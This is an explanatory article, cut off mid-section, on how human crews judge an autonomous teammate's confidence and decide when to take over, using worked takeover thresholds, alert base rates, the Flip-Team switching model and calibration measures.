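# How crews can tell when an autonomous teammate is unsure, and when they should take over the decision

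## What it means for a machine to be unsure and for a crew to arbitrate

Ships, aircraft and ground stations increasingly work with machines that sense, classify and act without waiting for an order at every step. An *autonomous teammate* is a machine that chooses its own actions within a task it shares with people. Its *crew* are the people who share the mission and can overrule the machine, on board or at a distance. Examples of autonomous teammates include navigation software on a ship's bridge, driverless cars with remote staff, and *collaborative combat aircraft*, which are uncrewed aircraft that fly with crewed fighters and carry out tasks by themselves. All of these machines make mistakes and meet conditions their builders did not foresee. Researchers, mostly in aviation, naval operations and driving, study how a crew can tell when a machine's decision may be unreliable and when people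 should take over.

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed aircraft flying ahead of a warship detects a contact closing on the ship. Its software labels the contact hostile and sends the label to the ship with a figure of 90 per cent. The ship's watch officer has about a minute to accept the label or overrule it. The officer could fire on an airliner by accepting a wrong label, or let a missile hit the ship by overruling a correct one.

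The time limit is plausible. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics raised this concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

### Doubt about the data, the picture and the action

The officer sees one number, and at least three different doubts could lie behind it.

Doubt about the data concerns the sensors, because rain, jamming or a failing receiver may have corrupted the track before any software interpreted it. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, Tate and Cooke's account of the British research project Intelligent Ship, reports that data from real ship systems contains a lot of noise and that designers often did not build the sensors with AI in mind.

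Doubt about the picture is doubt about what a contact is. The *tactical picture* is the compiled account of who and what is nearby, where it is heading and whether it is a threat. This doubt can remain even when the sensors work perfectly. An airliner off its route with a dead transponder and a patrol aircraft both give a clean radar track, so a clean track may not be enough to tell them apart.

Doubt about the action is uncertainty about what to do, which can arise even when the contact is certainly a hostile patrol aircraft. If the aircraft has begun to turn away, whether to fire, warn, manoeuvre or wait depends on orders, the law and the losses the commander can accept.

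A designer can separate a robot's questions about its surroundings from its questions about what to do. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2001 robot from Fong's thesis work that sent questions to a person while it found its way over rough ground. It could ask about its surroundings ("Are these rocks?") or about its next action ("Can I drive through?"), and the person could answer either question without taking over the driving.

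The distinction matters because each kind of doubt has a different remedy. A second sensor may settle doubt about the data. A person can often settle doubt about the picture by drawing on something the aircraft does not know, such as the civil flight schedule. More sensing will not settle doubt about what to do, such as whether to fire on a retreating enemy. One kind of doubt can also be present without another. When a ship's radar is badly jammed, it may still be obvious that the ship should change course, because doing so does little harm whatever the contact turns out to be. An officer who sees only "90 per cent" cannot tell which kind of doubt accounts for the other 10, and so does not know what to check in the minute available.

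### High confidence and wrong answers

*Confidence* is a machine's estimate of the chance that its judgement or action is right. Calling a machine unsure means that this estimate is low, and implies nothing about feelings. Software usually computes the estimate from the same data and model that produced the judgement or action, so both can be wrong at once. For example, if an enemy transmitter creates a convincing false track, an autonomous aircraft may label it hostile with very high confidence.

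*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the machine is in fact right. A perfectly calibrated machine satisfies, for every level of confidence *p*,

P(judgement is right | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

If the aircraft labels 1,000 contacts at 90 per cent confidence and 900 of those labels are right, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration describes the whole set, so it does not show which 100 labels are wrong, and it can hide conditions in which the aircraft is much less accurate. Suppose 950 of the contacts appeared over waters like those in the training data, and the aircraft got 890 of them right. The other 50 appeared over a strait it had never flown above, and it got 10 right. The total is still 900 in 1,000, but over the strait, labels given at 90 per cent confidence were right only one time in five.

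The strait is an *untrained situation*, meaning that its conditions differ from those the machine was trained or tested in. Engineers call this "out of distribution". Shively, Lachter and colleagues write in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* that automation tends to break, often catastrophically, when it leaves the "comfort zone" of its design. This is a particular problem for navies because, as Tate and Cooke point out, warships rarely repeat the same task in the same conditions, and high-threat encounters are the rarest of all. The data are therefore likely to be scarcest where a mistake would do the most harm.

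A *silent failure* is an error the machine makes without any sign of doubt, as when the aircraft labels an airliner over the strait hostile with 90 per cent confidence and no warning. Its opposite, the *handover request*, is a signal from the machine for a person to take the decision. Designers can tie such requests to low confidence, so that anything under 70 per cent, say, goes to the officer with an alarm. A crew that only waits for the alarm will miss every silent failure, because the alarm depends on the machine's own confidence estimate.

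The remaining terms describe the people. *Reliance* is acting on the machine's output, or leaving it in control, without checking. The officer who accepts "hostile" without opening the track is relying on the aircraft. This is reasonable in itself, since nobody can check everything in a minute with other contacts on the screen, but it becomes a problem when people rely on the machine where they should be checking it. *Trust calibration* means matching a person's trust to how reliable the machine is in the case at hand, so that the officer relies on the labels in familiar waters and checks them over the strait. In *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, written for the US research organisation MITRE, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) recommend that machines support this by showing their information sources, the limits of their effectiveness and the uncertainty attached.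 Trust calibration is separate from the calibration of the machine's figures, which can be perfect even while an officer who remembers one bad error ignores them all.

*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. For the officer, that might mean knowing that the contact is descending, that it is heading towards an airport, and that it will turn away from the ship in two minutes. *Transparency* is showing people what the machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. A transparent display would add that the label is based on radar alone, that the aircraft has received no transponder signal, and that it predicts the contact will reach missile range in four minutes. The officer may still lack situation awareness if there was no time to read the display.

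### Arbitration between machines, and by people

*Arbitration* is deciding whose judgement prevails when the machine is unsure, or when people and machines disagree. Engineers also use the word for a process entirely inside the software, which Tate and Cooke define as resolving conflicting outputs or proposed courses of action from two or more machine agents in an explainable way. For example, one arbitrating program might choose between two navigation programs, and a higher-level one might then rank the resulting plans against the power the ship has available. Arbitrating programs can follow fixed rules, search for an optimum, learn from reward signals, or combine prior beliefs with new data by Bayesian methods.

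When a program arbitrates between machines, it changes what is left for people to arbitrate. Suppose one machine labels a contact hostile at 90 per cent, and the ship's own classifier labels it a civil airliner at 70 per cent. An arbitrating program compares the two scores and keeps "hostile". If the display shows only that label, the officer loses the best available warning, which is that the two machines disagreed. This is why there is an emphasis on making arbitration explainable.

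In arbitration, the officer decides whether the machine's judgement should stand. The officer has to notice when the machine is unsure, even if it hasn't signalled doubt, decide whether to step in, and predict what the machine will do if left alone or overruled. A *takeover* is the moment at which a person assumes a decision or control that the machine held. If the officer overrules an aircraft's "hostile" label for a contact, the aircraft might keep tracking that contact, fly home, or turn to the next contact on its list, and the officer ought to know which before giving the order.

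*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter by an expert committee of the US National Academies, lists similar conditions that a NATO policy working group set for meaningful human control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system and its environment. An override button does not guarantee any of these. Time is the condition most easily lost. If reading the display takes 20 seconds and an order to hold fire takes another 15 to reach the weapons, an officer with one minute to decide has 25 seconds left to think.

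### In the loop and on the loop

A person *in the loop* approves each action before the machine carries it out. A person *on the loop* supervises while the machine acts and can overrule it. If the officer does nothing before the minute runs out, the ship holds fire when the officer is in the loop and fires when the officer is on the loop. Fong's robot followed the on-the-loop pattern in a less dangerous setting, deciding for itself if no answer came in time.

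The Pentagon's 2023 directive, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. That includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches these roughly to on-the-loop control, and matches in-the-loop control to "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. The same machine can fall into either class, because the class depends on how much its users let it do as well as on what it can do. Anduril, for example, has marketed its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023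 that the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement.

Staying alert is harder when supervising a machine than when approving its decisions. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a NATO-linked air power centre, warns that long quiet periods, monotony and fatigue all breed complacency, and favours designs that require active consent. People may also hesitate to overrule a machine for fear that their own judgement is wrong, and the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* predicts that this hesitation will grow as machines improve. Such hesitation is not always a weakness, because deferring to the aircraft may be the correct decision if it is right more often than the officer on similar contacts.

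The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* recommends that operators watch for systemic breakdown, such as engagements drifting from the expected pattern, instead of second-guessing individual calls under fire. An officer might notice, for example, that the aircraft has labelled six contacts hostile in an hour along a civil air route. This is probably a better use of the officer's time than spending sixty seconds examining one track, though it would not protect the first of the six contacts. A writer at War on the Rocks wants to drop the loop vocabulary because it implies a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack. That complaint is fair for a missile already in flight, but the terms are still useful because they specify what happens when nobody answers.

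### Observability, predictability and directability

Designers who want a crew to manage all this usually aim for three properties. Johnson and colleagues define *observability* as showing others the relevant parts of one's status and of one's knowledge of the team, task and environment. *Predictability* means acting consistently enough that others can rely on one's actions when planning their own. *Directability* means being able to direct others and be directed by them.

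Observability, predictability and directability correspond fairly closely to the officer's tasks. Observability lets the officer notice that the label rests on one jammed radar. Predictability lets the officer foresee that the aircraft will move closer to identify the contact before it does anything else. Directability lets the officer order the aircraft to hold or to take a second look from another angle, which is often a better use of the minute than a yes or no. Johnson and colleagues caution that too much information can be as harmful as too little, and they advise designers to provide enough of each property for the task.

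Engineers have turned these aims into written requirements. McDermott and colleagues specify that a machine must communicate the uncertainty in its projections, recognise when to ask for help, direct the operator's attention early enough for the operator to intervene effectively, and let the operator take partial or full manual control. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 such requirements from 14 sources into six broad categories. Its example of decision support is an aid that notifies the person when it lacks the data to recommend anything, and its authority category gives only humans the power to override. These requirements describe what a good teammate would do, but whether a given machine can recognise that it lacks data has to be tested separately.

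Crews can also increase predictability through *working agreements*, which Shively and colleagues at NASA propose. These set out before a mission who is responsible for what and under which conditions. For example, the watch officer and the aircraft's operators might agree that any contact within ten miles of a civil air route goes to a person, whatever the machine's confidence. Such a rule catches some silent failures because it does not depend on the machine's assessment of its own reliability, but it only covers situations that someone anticipated.

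### From supervisory control to human-autonomy teams

The oldest idea in the field is *supervisory control*, in which a person sets the goals, monitors operations, and intervenes when they are abnormal. The National Academies trace the term to a 1934 study of factory workers. In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues applied it to machines, along with a scale of automation levels. This approach relies on someone dividing the work sensibly between person and machine. Johnson and colleagues object that whether the person or the machine is better at a task depends on the situation. Researchers on adjustable autonomy responded with systems that change the division during the mission, and found that the hard part was identifying what to adjust and when.

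Accidents led aviation to address the problem. By the 1970s mechanical failures had become rare enough that crew error caused most new airline accidents. Shively and colleagues cite one airliner that ran out of fuel and another whose crew was distracted by a faulty landing-gear indicator. Airlines responded with *crew resource management*, which trains pilots to speak up, cross-check one another and expect errors. Meanwhile, human-factors researchers studied how people use automation badly. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley popularised the terms *misuse*, for relying on automation too much, and *disuse*, for neglecting automation that would have helped. Accepting every label from the aircraft's classifier without checking is misuse, and an officer who switches the classifier off after a false alarm may be guilty of disuse.

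Research on human-autonomy teams joined these strands. An early example, *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning, since many joint systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly. NASA researchers later added two-way communication about goals and reasons to these requirements.

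The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that the word "teammate" will mislead and disappoint users, and prefers terms such as "supertools" that leave people plainly in charge. The National Academies committee kept the word because person and machine depend on each other's work and military teams have long included animals. It said that being on a team does not imply equal authority. It also conceded that AI systems at the time fell well short of being effective teammates, and that researchers had described such teams but not yet measured which of their characteristics matter most.

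## The theory of when taking over is worth it

Taking over uses time and attention even when it succeeds, and it may come too late to matter. The watch officer deciding whether to overrule the aircraft's "hostile" label must therefore consider more than which of them is usually right. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offered an early method for choosing between a person and an automatic system. It compares their expected value on the same failure-detection task, based on how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how serious those errors would be, and how common failures are. The method determines who should be assigned the task, but a crew in mid-mission has a slightly different problem because the machine is already doing the task and the crew has limited time to step in.

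### A rule for a single decision

Let *q* be the chance that the machine's decision is right, *r* the chance that the person's would be, and *t* the chance that the person finishes in time. If the person does not finish, the machine's choice stands. *C* is the loss from a wrong decision, and *h* is the loss from taking over, including the effort and the neglect of other contacts.

If the crew stays out, the expected cost is

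(1 − *q*)*C*.

If the person tries to take over, the expected cost is

*t*(1 − *r*)*C* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*)*C* + *h*.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *t*(*r* − *q*)*C* − *h*. Taking over pays when this is positive, that is, when

*t*(*r* − *q*)*C* > *h*, or equivalently *q* < *r* − *h*/(*tC*).

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100, a takeover counts as a loss of 5, and the officer is right 85 per cent of the time. With an even chance of finishing in time (*t* = 0.5), the officer should step in when *q*, the probability that the machine's label is right, is below 0.85 − 5/50 = 0.75. If *t* drops to 0.25, the threshold drops to 0.65. Even an officer who is certain to finish should leave a label alone when *q* is above 0.80, because any gain in accuracy would be too small to make up for the loss from taking over. When *t* is below about 0.06, no takeover is worthwhile,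 even if the machine is certainly wrong.

The crew sees only the machine's confidence, not *q*. Suppose the aircraft displays 0.80 for a label that really has a 0.60 chance of being right, and *t* is 0.5. Going by the display, a takeover would lose 2.5 (0.5 × 0.05 × 100 − 5), so the officer stays out and the team misses an expected gain of 7.5 (0.5 × 0.25 × 100 − 5). Underconfidence also does harm. If the machine displays 0.60 when the true chance is 0.80, the officer takes over at an expected loss of 2.5. Overconfidence loses the most when the crew is quick. For an officer with a 90 per cent chance of finishing, the displayed 0.80 is still just above the threshold, and the missed gain is 17.5.

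The rule assumes that the loss from a failed takeover is at most *h*, but a half-finished takeover of a moving vehicle can leave nobody properly in control. It also uses the same *C* for every error, although firing on an airliner and letting a missile through are not equally bad. The value of *r* must be the officer's accuracy on this kind of contact, given the information available. An officer who is right 85 per cent of the time in general may do no better than the aircraft when both depend on the same jammed radar.

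### The Flip-Team model

In many tasks control passes back and forth, and the value of taking over now depends on who will be in control later. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) addresses this with a model called Flip-Team. The model derives from games in which adversaries fight over control of a system. Banik and Hovakimyan had already adapted those games to partners with a common goal in *Flip Co-op* (2025).

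Flip-Team divides a task into short steps, and at each step either the person or the machine holds authority. The person keeps authority unless both agree to pass it to the machine. When the machine holds authority, the person must try to override it to take over. The attempt always succeeds if the machine has requested a handover. Otherwise, it succeeds with probability *p*, which Banik and Hovakimyan call the *override propensity*.

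Every step has a running cost, such as tracking error or energy, that depends on who is in control. Switching control adds a cost of *H* if the person does it, for the mental effort and the shift of attention, or *A* if the machine does it. Working backwards from the last step, the model calculates the expected remaining cost with the person in control, *V*(person), and with the machine in control, *V*(machine). The difference, *V*(machine) − *V*(person), is what the team would save if the person had control from the next step on. While the machine is in control, the team has three options.

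| Outcome | Expected remaining cost | Cheapest when the gap is |
|---|---|---|
| Retain: the machine keeps control | *V*(machine) | below *H*/*p* |
| Override: the person tries to take control alone | *p* *V*(person) + (1 − *p*) *V*(machine) + *H* | between *H*/*p* and *A*/(1 − *p*) |
| Agreed handoff: both act | *V*(person) + *H* + *A* | above *A*/(1 − *p*) |

The threshold *H*/*p* comes from comparing the losses from retaining and overriding. An attempted override avoids the gap with probability *p* but adds a loss of *H*, so it is worthwhile when *p* times the gap exceeds *H*. This is the takeover rule with *p* in place of *t*, *H* in place of *h*, and the gap in place of (*r* − *q*)*C*. An agreed handoff removes the risk that the override fails, but adds *A* to the total loss.

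With *H* = 0.3, *A* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.7, the machine should keep control when the gap is under 0.43, the person should override between 0.43 and 0.67, and the two should agree on a handoff above that. Overriding is never the best choice when *p* is below *H*/(*H* + *A*), which here is 0.6. The team should then agree on a handoff only if the gap is more than *H* + *A*, or 0.5, and otherwise leave the machine alone. The published conditions are looser. At *p* = 0.4 they prescribe a handoff for any gap above 0.33, although by the paper's own cost table a handoff at a gap of 0.4 is 0.1 worse than doing nothing.

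Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated quadrotor, a small four-rotor aircraft, descending to a target altitude over three seconds. A computer controller that corrected errors quickly at high cost stood in for the human, and a slower, lower-cost one stood in for the machine. Averaged over 1,000 random starts, Flip-Team's total cost was 40.5, which is 6 per cent less than with the simulated human always in control (43.2) and 11 per cent less than with the machine always in control (45.6). The paper's conclusion reports savings of 35 and 47 per cent, which its results table does not support. Handing control to the simulated human whenever the tracking error passed a fixed limit gave a total cost of 55.3, higher than never switching. This is a useful warning for designers who tie handover requests to a single symptom. Flip-Team's advantage is less informative, because the policy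 was optimal for a simulation whose costs and probabilities it already knew.

A companion paper, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), gives the proof and applies the model to a simulated car keeping to its lane. Switching control between the human and the machine lowered the bound on the worst-case cost by 18.65 per cent compared with the machine always driving. Leaving the simulated human in control throughout lowered it by 17.64 per cent, so switching added only about one percentage point. The paper also varies *p* in a simpler system and finds that the best policy is sensitive to it. Overriding was worthwhile only once *p* reached about 0.68, and at 0.9 it was the best choice in 32 of 40 steps.

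That sensitivity is a problem because nobody has fitted *p* to real operators. For the quadrotor, Banik and Hovakimyan set it by hand at 0.3 for the start of the descent, 0.7 for the middle and 0.4 for the end. The two papers also define *p* differently. In the quadrotor paper, it is the likelihood that the person will use their authority to override, which drops when an operator is tired or trusting. In the companion paper, it is the chance that an attempted override succeeds, given interface delays. The algebra is identical, but an officer who has already decided to act needs only the chance of success. The likelihood that the officer will use the authority matters more to a designer deciding whether to rely on the officer at all. When that likelihood is too low, the quadrotor paper recommends alerting the person or making takeovers easier.

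Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating *p* from logs as the share of opportunities at which the person overrode the machine. This raw share can mislead. If an aircraft gets 95 of 100 labels right and the officer overrules four of the five wrong ones, the estimated propensity is 0.04, even though the officer overruled 80 per cent of the wrong labels. Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that propensity may vary with the situation and leave that case to future work.

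### Alerts and base rates

An officer with a full screen cannot weigh *q* for every label, so alerts have to pick out the doubtful ones. Engineers analyse such alerts with *signal detection theory*, a method from the 1940s for decisions based on noisy evidence. The "signal" here is a wrong decision by the machine. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight of AI systems as a signal detection task, and notes that people can miss the relevant cues because of a poor interface or too little time or training.

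In the simplest model, an alert system reduces its evidence about a decision to one number and fires when that number passes a threshold. It can catch a wrong decision, miss it, fire on a good one, or correctly stay silent. Its performance depends on the threshold and on its *sensitivity*, written *d′*, which is the distance between the number's average value for wrong decisions and its average for good ones, measured in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but produces more false alerts, and only better sensitivity reduces both misses and false alerts.

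Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the best threshold. The alert should fire when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a good one, where

*β* = (share of good decisions ÷ share of wrong ones) × (extra cost of a false alert ÷ extra cost of a miss).

If 2 per cent of the machine's decisions are wrong, the first ratio is 49. Suppose a check costs 5 and always corrects an error, and an uncorrected error costs 100. A false alert then costs an extra 5 and a miss an extra 95, so *β* is about 2.6. This means the alert should fire whenever the chance of an error exceeds 5 per cent, the same threshold the takeover rule gives when *r* and *t* are both 1. The officer in the earlier example, with *r* = 0.85 and *t* = 0.5, should act only when that chance exceeds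 25 per cent. If a designer sets the alert threshold for a perfect crew, a real crew would do better to ignore many of the alerts.

When errors are rare, most alerts are also false, even if the alert system is good. For example, suppose an alert catches 90 per cent of wrong decisions and fires on only 5 per cent of good ones. If 200 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, 180 of those trigger an alert, but so do 490 of the 9,800 good ones. Only 180 of the 670 alerts, about 27 per cent, are true. To make half of them true without catching fewer errors, the designer would have to cut the false-alert rate from 5 per cent of good decisions to about 1.8 per cent.

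An alert raises the chance of an error from 2 to 27 per cent, but this still leaves *q* at 0.73. That is just under the threshold of 0.75 for an officer with *t* = 0.5, whose expected gain from taking over is less than 1. For an officer with *t* = 0.25, the alert alone does not make taking over worthwhile.

Air traffic control has this problem. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) examined how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. It estimated that 62 per cent of en-route alerts about conflicting aircraft and 91 per cent of those about low altitude were nuisance alerts.

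### Why false alerts and misses change behaviour differently

Human-factors researchers distinguish *compliance*, which is responding when an alert fires, from *reliance*, which in its narrow sense is carrying on without checking when no alert fires. How much a crew should comply depends on how many alerts are true, and how much it should rely on the absence of an alert depends on how many decisions made without one are wrong. Two ways of making the example alert worse affect these figures differently.

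| Alert system | Alerts that are true | Silent decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors, fires on 5% of good decisions | 27% | 0.21% |
| Catches 90% of errors, fires on 20% of good decisions | 8% | 0.25% |
| Catches 50% of errors, fires on 5% of good decisions | 17% | 1.1% |

Extra false alerts make each alert much less credible but barely change the risk that a problem is present when the system is silent. The crew has reason to respond to alerts slowly or not at all, the "cry wolf" effect, but can safely do other work while nothing sounds. Extra misses make silence five times as risky, so the crew has to keep checking the raw data and its other tasks suffer. Misses also lower the share of alerts that are true, so the effects of the two errors are not fully separate.

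Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested the idea on student pilots who did a tracking task, similar to controlling an aircraft, while watching a display for traffic conflicts. In one experiment the alert made 10 false alerts and 10 misses in 80 events. In another, with 12 new pilots, it made 16 false alerts and 4 misses. The pilots whose alert missed fewer conflicts tracked about 11 per cent more accurately, as expected if they spent less time checking the display while the alert was silent. They were also about a second slower to respond to conflicts in some conditions, which fits the cry-wolf effect of more false alerts.

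More surprisingly, they were far better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with a *d′* of 3.38 compared with 1.89, although the two alerts were about equally sensitive. Wickens and Colcombe think slower responses helped, because a conflict becomes clearer as it develops, but they could not fully explain the difference. They favour a low threshold but are cautious about rare events. About half of their events were real conflicts and about 70 per cent of the second group's alerts were true, so the results may not apply to a system where three alerts in four are false.

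Wickens, Dixon and colleagues also found support for the distinction in eye-tracking data. Their study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, compared drone operators whose monitoring aid was 60 per cent reliable and prone either to false alerts or to misses.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities. Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false, but contrary to the simple theory, controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert fired, since they had their own view of the traffic and did not need the alert to know where to look. An officer whose only information about a contact comes from an uncrewed aircraft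 over the horizon is more likely to respond slowly to true alerts, or ignore them, after many false ones (the cry-wolf effect).

### When a second judge adds little

It is natural to assume that a person and a machine together must beat either alone. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most that a person can gain from a yes-or-no alert, assuming that the two have independent information. To a good approximation the combined sensitivity is

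*d′*(team) = √(*d′*(person)² + *d′*(machine)² − 0.3 *d′*(person) *d′*(machine)).

If the person and the machine each have a sensitivity of 1, the team's sensitivity is about 1.3. If the machine has 2 and the person has 1, the team reaches 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. The gain is probably even smaller in practice, because the person and the machine often see the same data.

Even this gain depends on the person giving the alert the right weight. The person should accept weaker evidence of an error when the alert fires and demand stronger evidence when it is silent. The size of this shift should depend only on how good the alert is. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people shifted too little for good alerts and too much for worthless ones. A team can then do worse than its better member alone. This risk is greatest when the two differ a lot in ability, which is a reason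 for the officer to defer to the aircraft on contacts where it is clearly the better judge.

Meyer and Kuchar's analysis covers only detection. They point out that alerts can also help experienced operators keep track of a situation or save them effort, which may justify an alert that doesn't improve accuracy.

### Acting now, waiting, or looking again

The officer can wait for another radar sweep before deciding, which may improve the officer's judgement but uses up time. Suppose *q* is 0.60 and *t* is 0.5, so that taking over now gains 7.5. If waiting would raise *r* from 0.85 to 0.95, it is better than taking over now only if *t* stays above 0.36. Below that, the officer would act too late too often for the improved judgement to make up for the delay.

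Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, found the same trade-off in driving, where the computer decides whether to step in. If it waits until the last moment, it will raise fewer false alarms, but its warnings leave the driver less time to react. They compared warning the driver with braking automatically. Braking prevents an accident if the computer correctly recognises both the danger and the driver's failure to respond. A warning also requires the driver to react in time. If the computer is right about the danger 95 per cent of the time and about the driver's inaction 98 per cent, braking prevents about 93 per cent of such accidents, while a warning that 70 per cent of drivers heed in time prevents about 65 per cent. But braking for no reason can cause a rear-end collision, which is worse than a needless warning.

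Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that people should not always have the final say when a decision must be made within seconds. Drivers in earlier simulator experiments by Inagaki and other colleagues only partly agreed. They readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were reluctant to accept a system that blocked a lane change they wanted to make.

The officer can also ask the aircraft to look again, which is worth doing only if the answer could change the decision. Suppose the label has a 0.60 chance of being right and an independent infrared camera correctly identifies such contacts 90 per cent of the time. The camera will confirm the label with probability 0.58, which raises *q* to 0.93, so the officer need not take over. It will contradict the label with probability 0.42, which lowers *q* to 0.14 and makes a takeover very worthwhile. If the second look leaves *t*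 at 0.4, the expected gain is about 9.8, compared with 7.5 for taking over immediately. The second look is not worthwhile if it leaves *t* below about 0.32.

A second look only helps if it can fail independently of the first. If the aircraft runs the same software on the same spoofed track, it will probably produce the same answer with the same confidence, and the officer will have wasted ten seconds.

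Another possibility is to buy time. If the ship can turn away and so raise *t* from 0.5 to 0.8, then with *q* at 0.60 the turn is worth 7.5, and the captain should order it if it costs less than that. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, analysed such delays from the machine's side, for software that can pass a decision to a person who may answer late or never. If *f*(*s*) is the probability density of an answer at time *s*, *Q*(*s*) the expected quality of that answer and *W*(*s*) the cost of having waited for it, then asking the person is worth

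∫ *f*(*s*)[*Q*(*s*) − *W*(*s*)] d*s*.

They concluded that the machine should take the decision back once the expected harm from waiting longer outweighs the advantage of the person's judgement over its own. They also concluded that giving the person more time helps most when that person is moderately likely to answer, because someone who almost never answers will not use the extra time and someone who answers at once does not need it.

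Scerri and colleagues came to this theory through failures of the software assistants that arranged meetings for their research group at the University of Southern California. At first, an assistant that had passed a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The group then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. A fixed time limit doesn't account for how much harm a wrong decision would do or whether the machine is fit to make it. The same objection applies to a weapon that fires when nobody answers within a minute.

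### What a crew can know

A crew can measure *t* fairly well by timing takeovers in drills and experiments, if the drills include the interruptions of a real watch. It can estimate *r* from training records, though an average over routine contacts may not apply to an unusual one. *C* is a judgement about what matters, and commanders can make it better before a mission than an officer can during one. *h* is harder to measure, because part of it is whatever the officer fails to notice elsewhere while dealing with this contact.

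The crew has the least direct knowledge of *q*. It can use the machine's record on similar contacts if someone later established what those contacts were, which may never happen in a conflict. Otherwise it has to rely on the machine's stated confidence, and the reliability of that confidence has to be tested. The whole calculation about alerts depends on the share of decisions that are wrong, which is uncertain for the same reason.

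The rule works without exact figures because mistakes near the threshold do little harm. If the officer knows only that *t* is between 0.25 and 0.5, the threshold lies between 0.65 and 0.75. At *q* = 0.70, taking over gains only 2.5 if *t* is 0.5 and loses only 1.25 if it is 0.25. Large errors in *q* do far more harm. An officer has no time for this arithmetic when a missile may be on its way, so the crew would have to work out the thresholds beforehand and write them into its working agreements. These could, for example, set a lower threshold for contacts that appear late.

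## Tests of whether machines know when they are unsure

The takeover rule works only if the aircraft's stated confidence is close to its real chance of being right. Engineers test this without a crew by running the aircraft's software on many cases with known answers and comparing its confidence with how often it is right. The accuracy of the stated confidence depends partly on how the software computes it.

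### Ways of computing confidence

The most common figure comes from the classifier itself. A neural network that labels contacts produces one raw score, *s*, for each label it knows. A formula called *softmax* then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent:

share of label *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ).

Raw scores of 4 for "hostile", 1 for "airliner" and 1 for "patrol aircraft" give "hostile" a share of 91 per cent. This share compares "hostile" only with the other labels on the network's list, so the network would still label a weather balloon as one of the three, possibly with a high share. Engineers often correct overconfident shares by *temperature scaling*, which divides every raw score by the same number. Dividing by 2 lowers "hostile" to 69 per cent. Engineers choose the divisor using contacts of known identity, so it suits the conditions in which they collected those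 contacts.

An *ensemble* is a group of networks, usually trained on the same data from different random starting points. Disagreement among them suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. However, networks trained on the same data can share a mistake and agree on the wrong label.

A *prediction set* replaces the single label with a list that contains the true label at a chosen rate, say 90 per cent. Engineers take a few hundred contacts of known identity that were not used in training and record the share the network gave to each contact's true label. They set the cut-off at the level that 90 per cent of those shares reach. For a new contact, the machine lists every label that reaches the cut-off. A list such as "hostile or airliner" shows the officer that the machine cannot separate the two. The guaranteed rate is an average over all contacts, and it holds only if new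 contacts resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that a similar guarantee for its own method does not hold if the data shift.

Detectors for unfamiliar inputs measure how far a new input lies from the training data. They can flag a strange radar return even when the classifier gives its label a high score. They don't measure whether the label is correct, so a new radar setting may trigger the detector when the label is right, and a false track that an enemy has modelled on a real missile may not trigger it.

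In *roll-outs*, the machine repeatedly simulates the task from the present situation and counts how many runs end well. Unlike the other methods, roll-outs can address doubt about the action, such as whether the aircraft can reach the contact in time. However, any error in the simulator carries over into the result.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose an aircraft labels ten contacts, and the crew later learns what they all were.

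| Stated confidence | Contacts | Labels right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 |

*Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and the share right, weighted by the size of each group. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, with a right label counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

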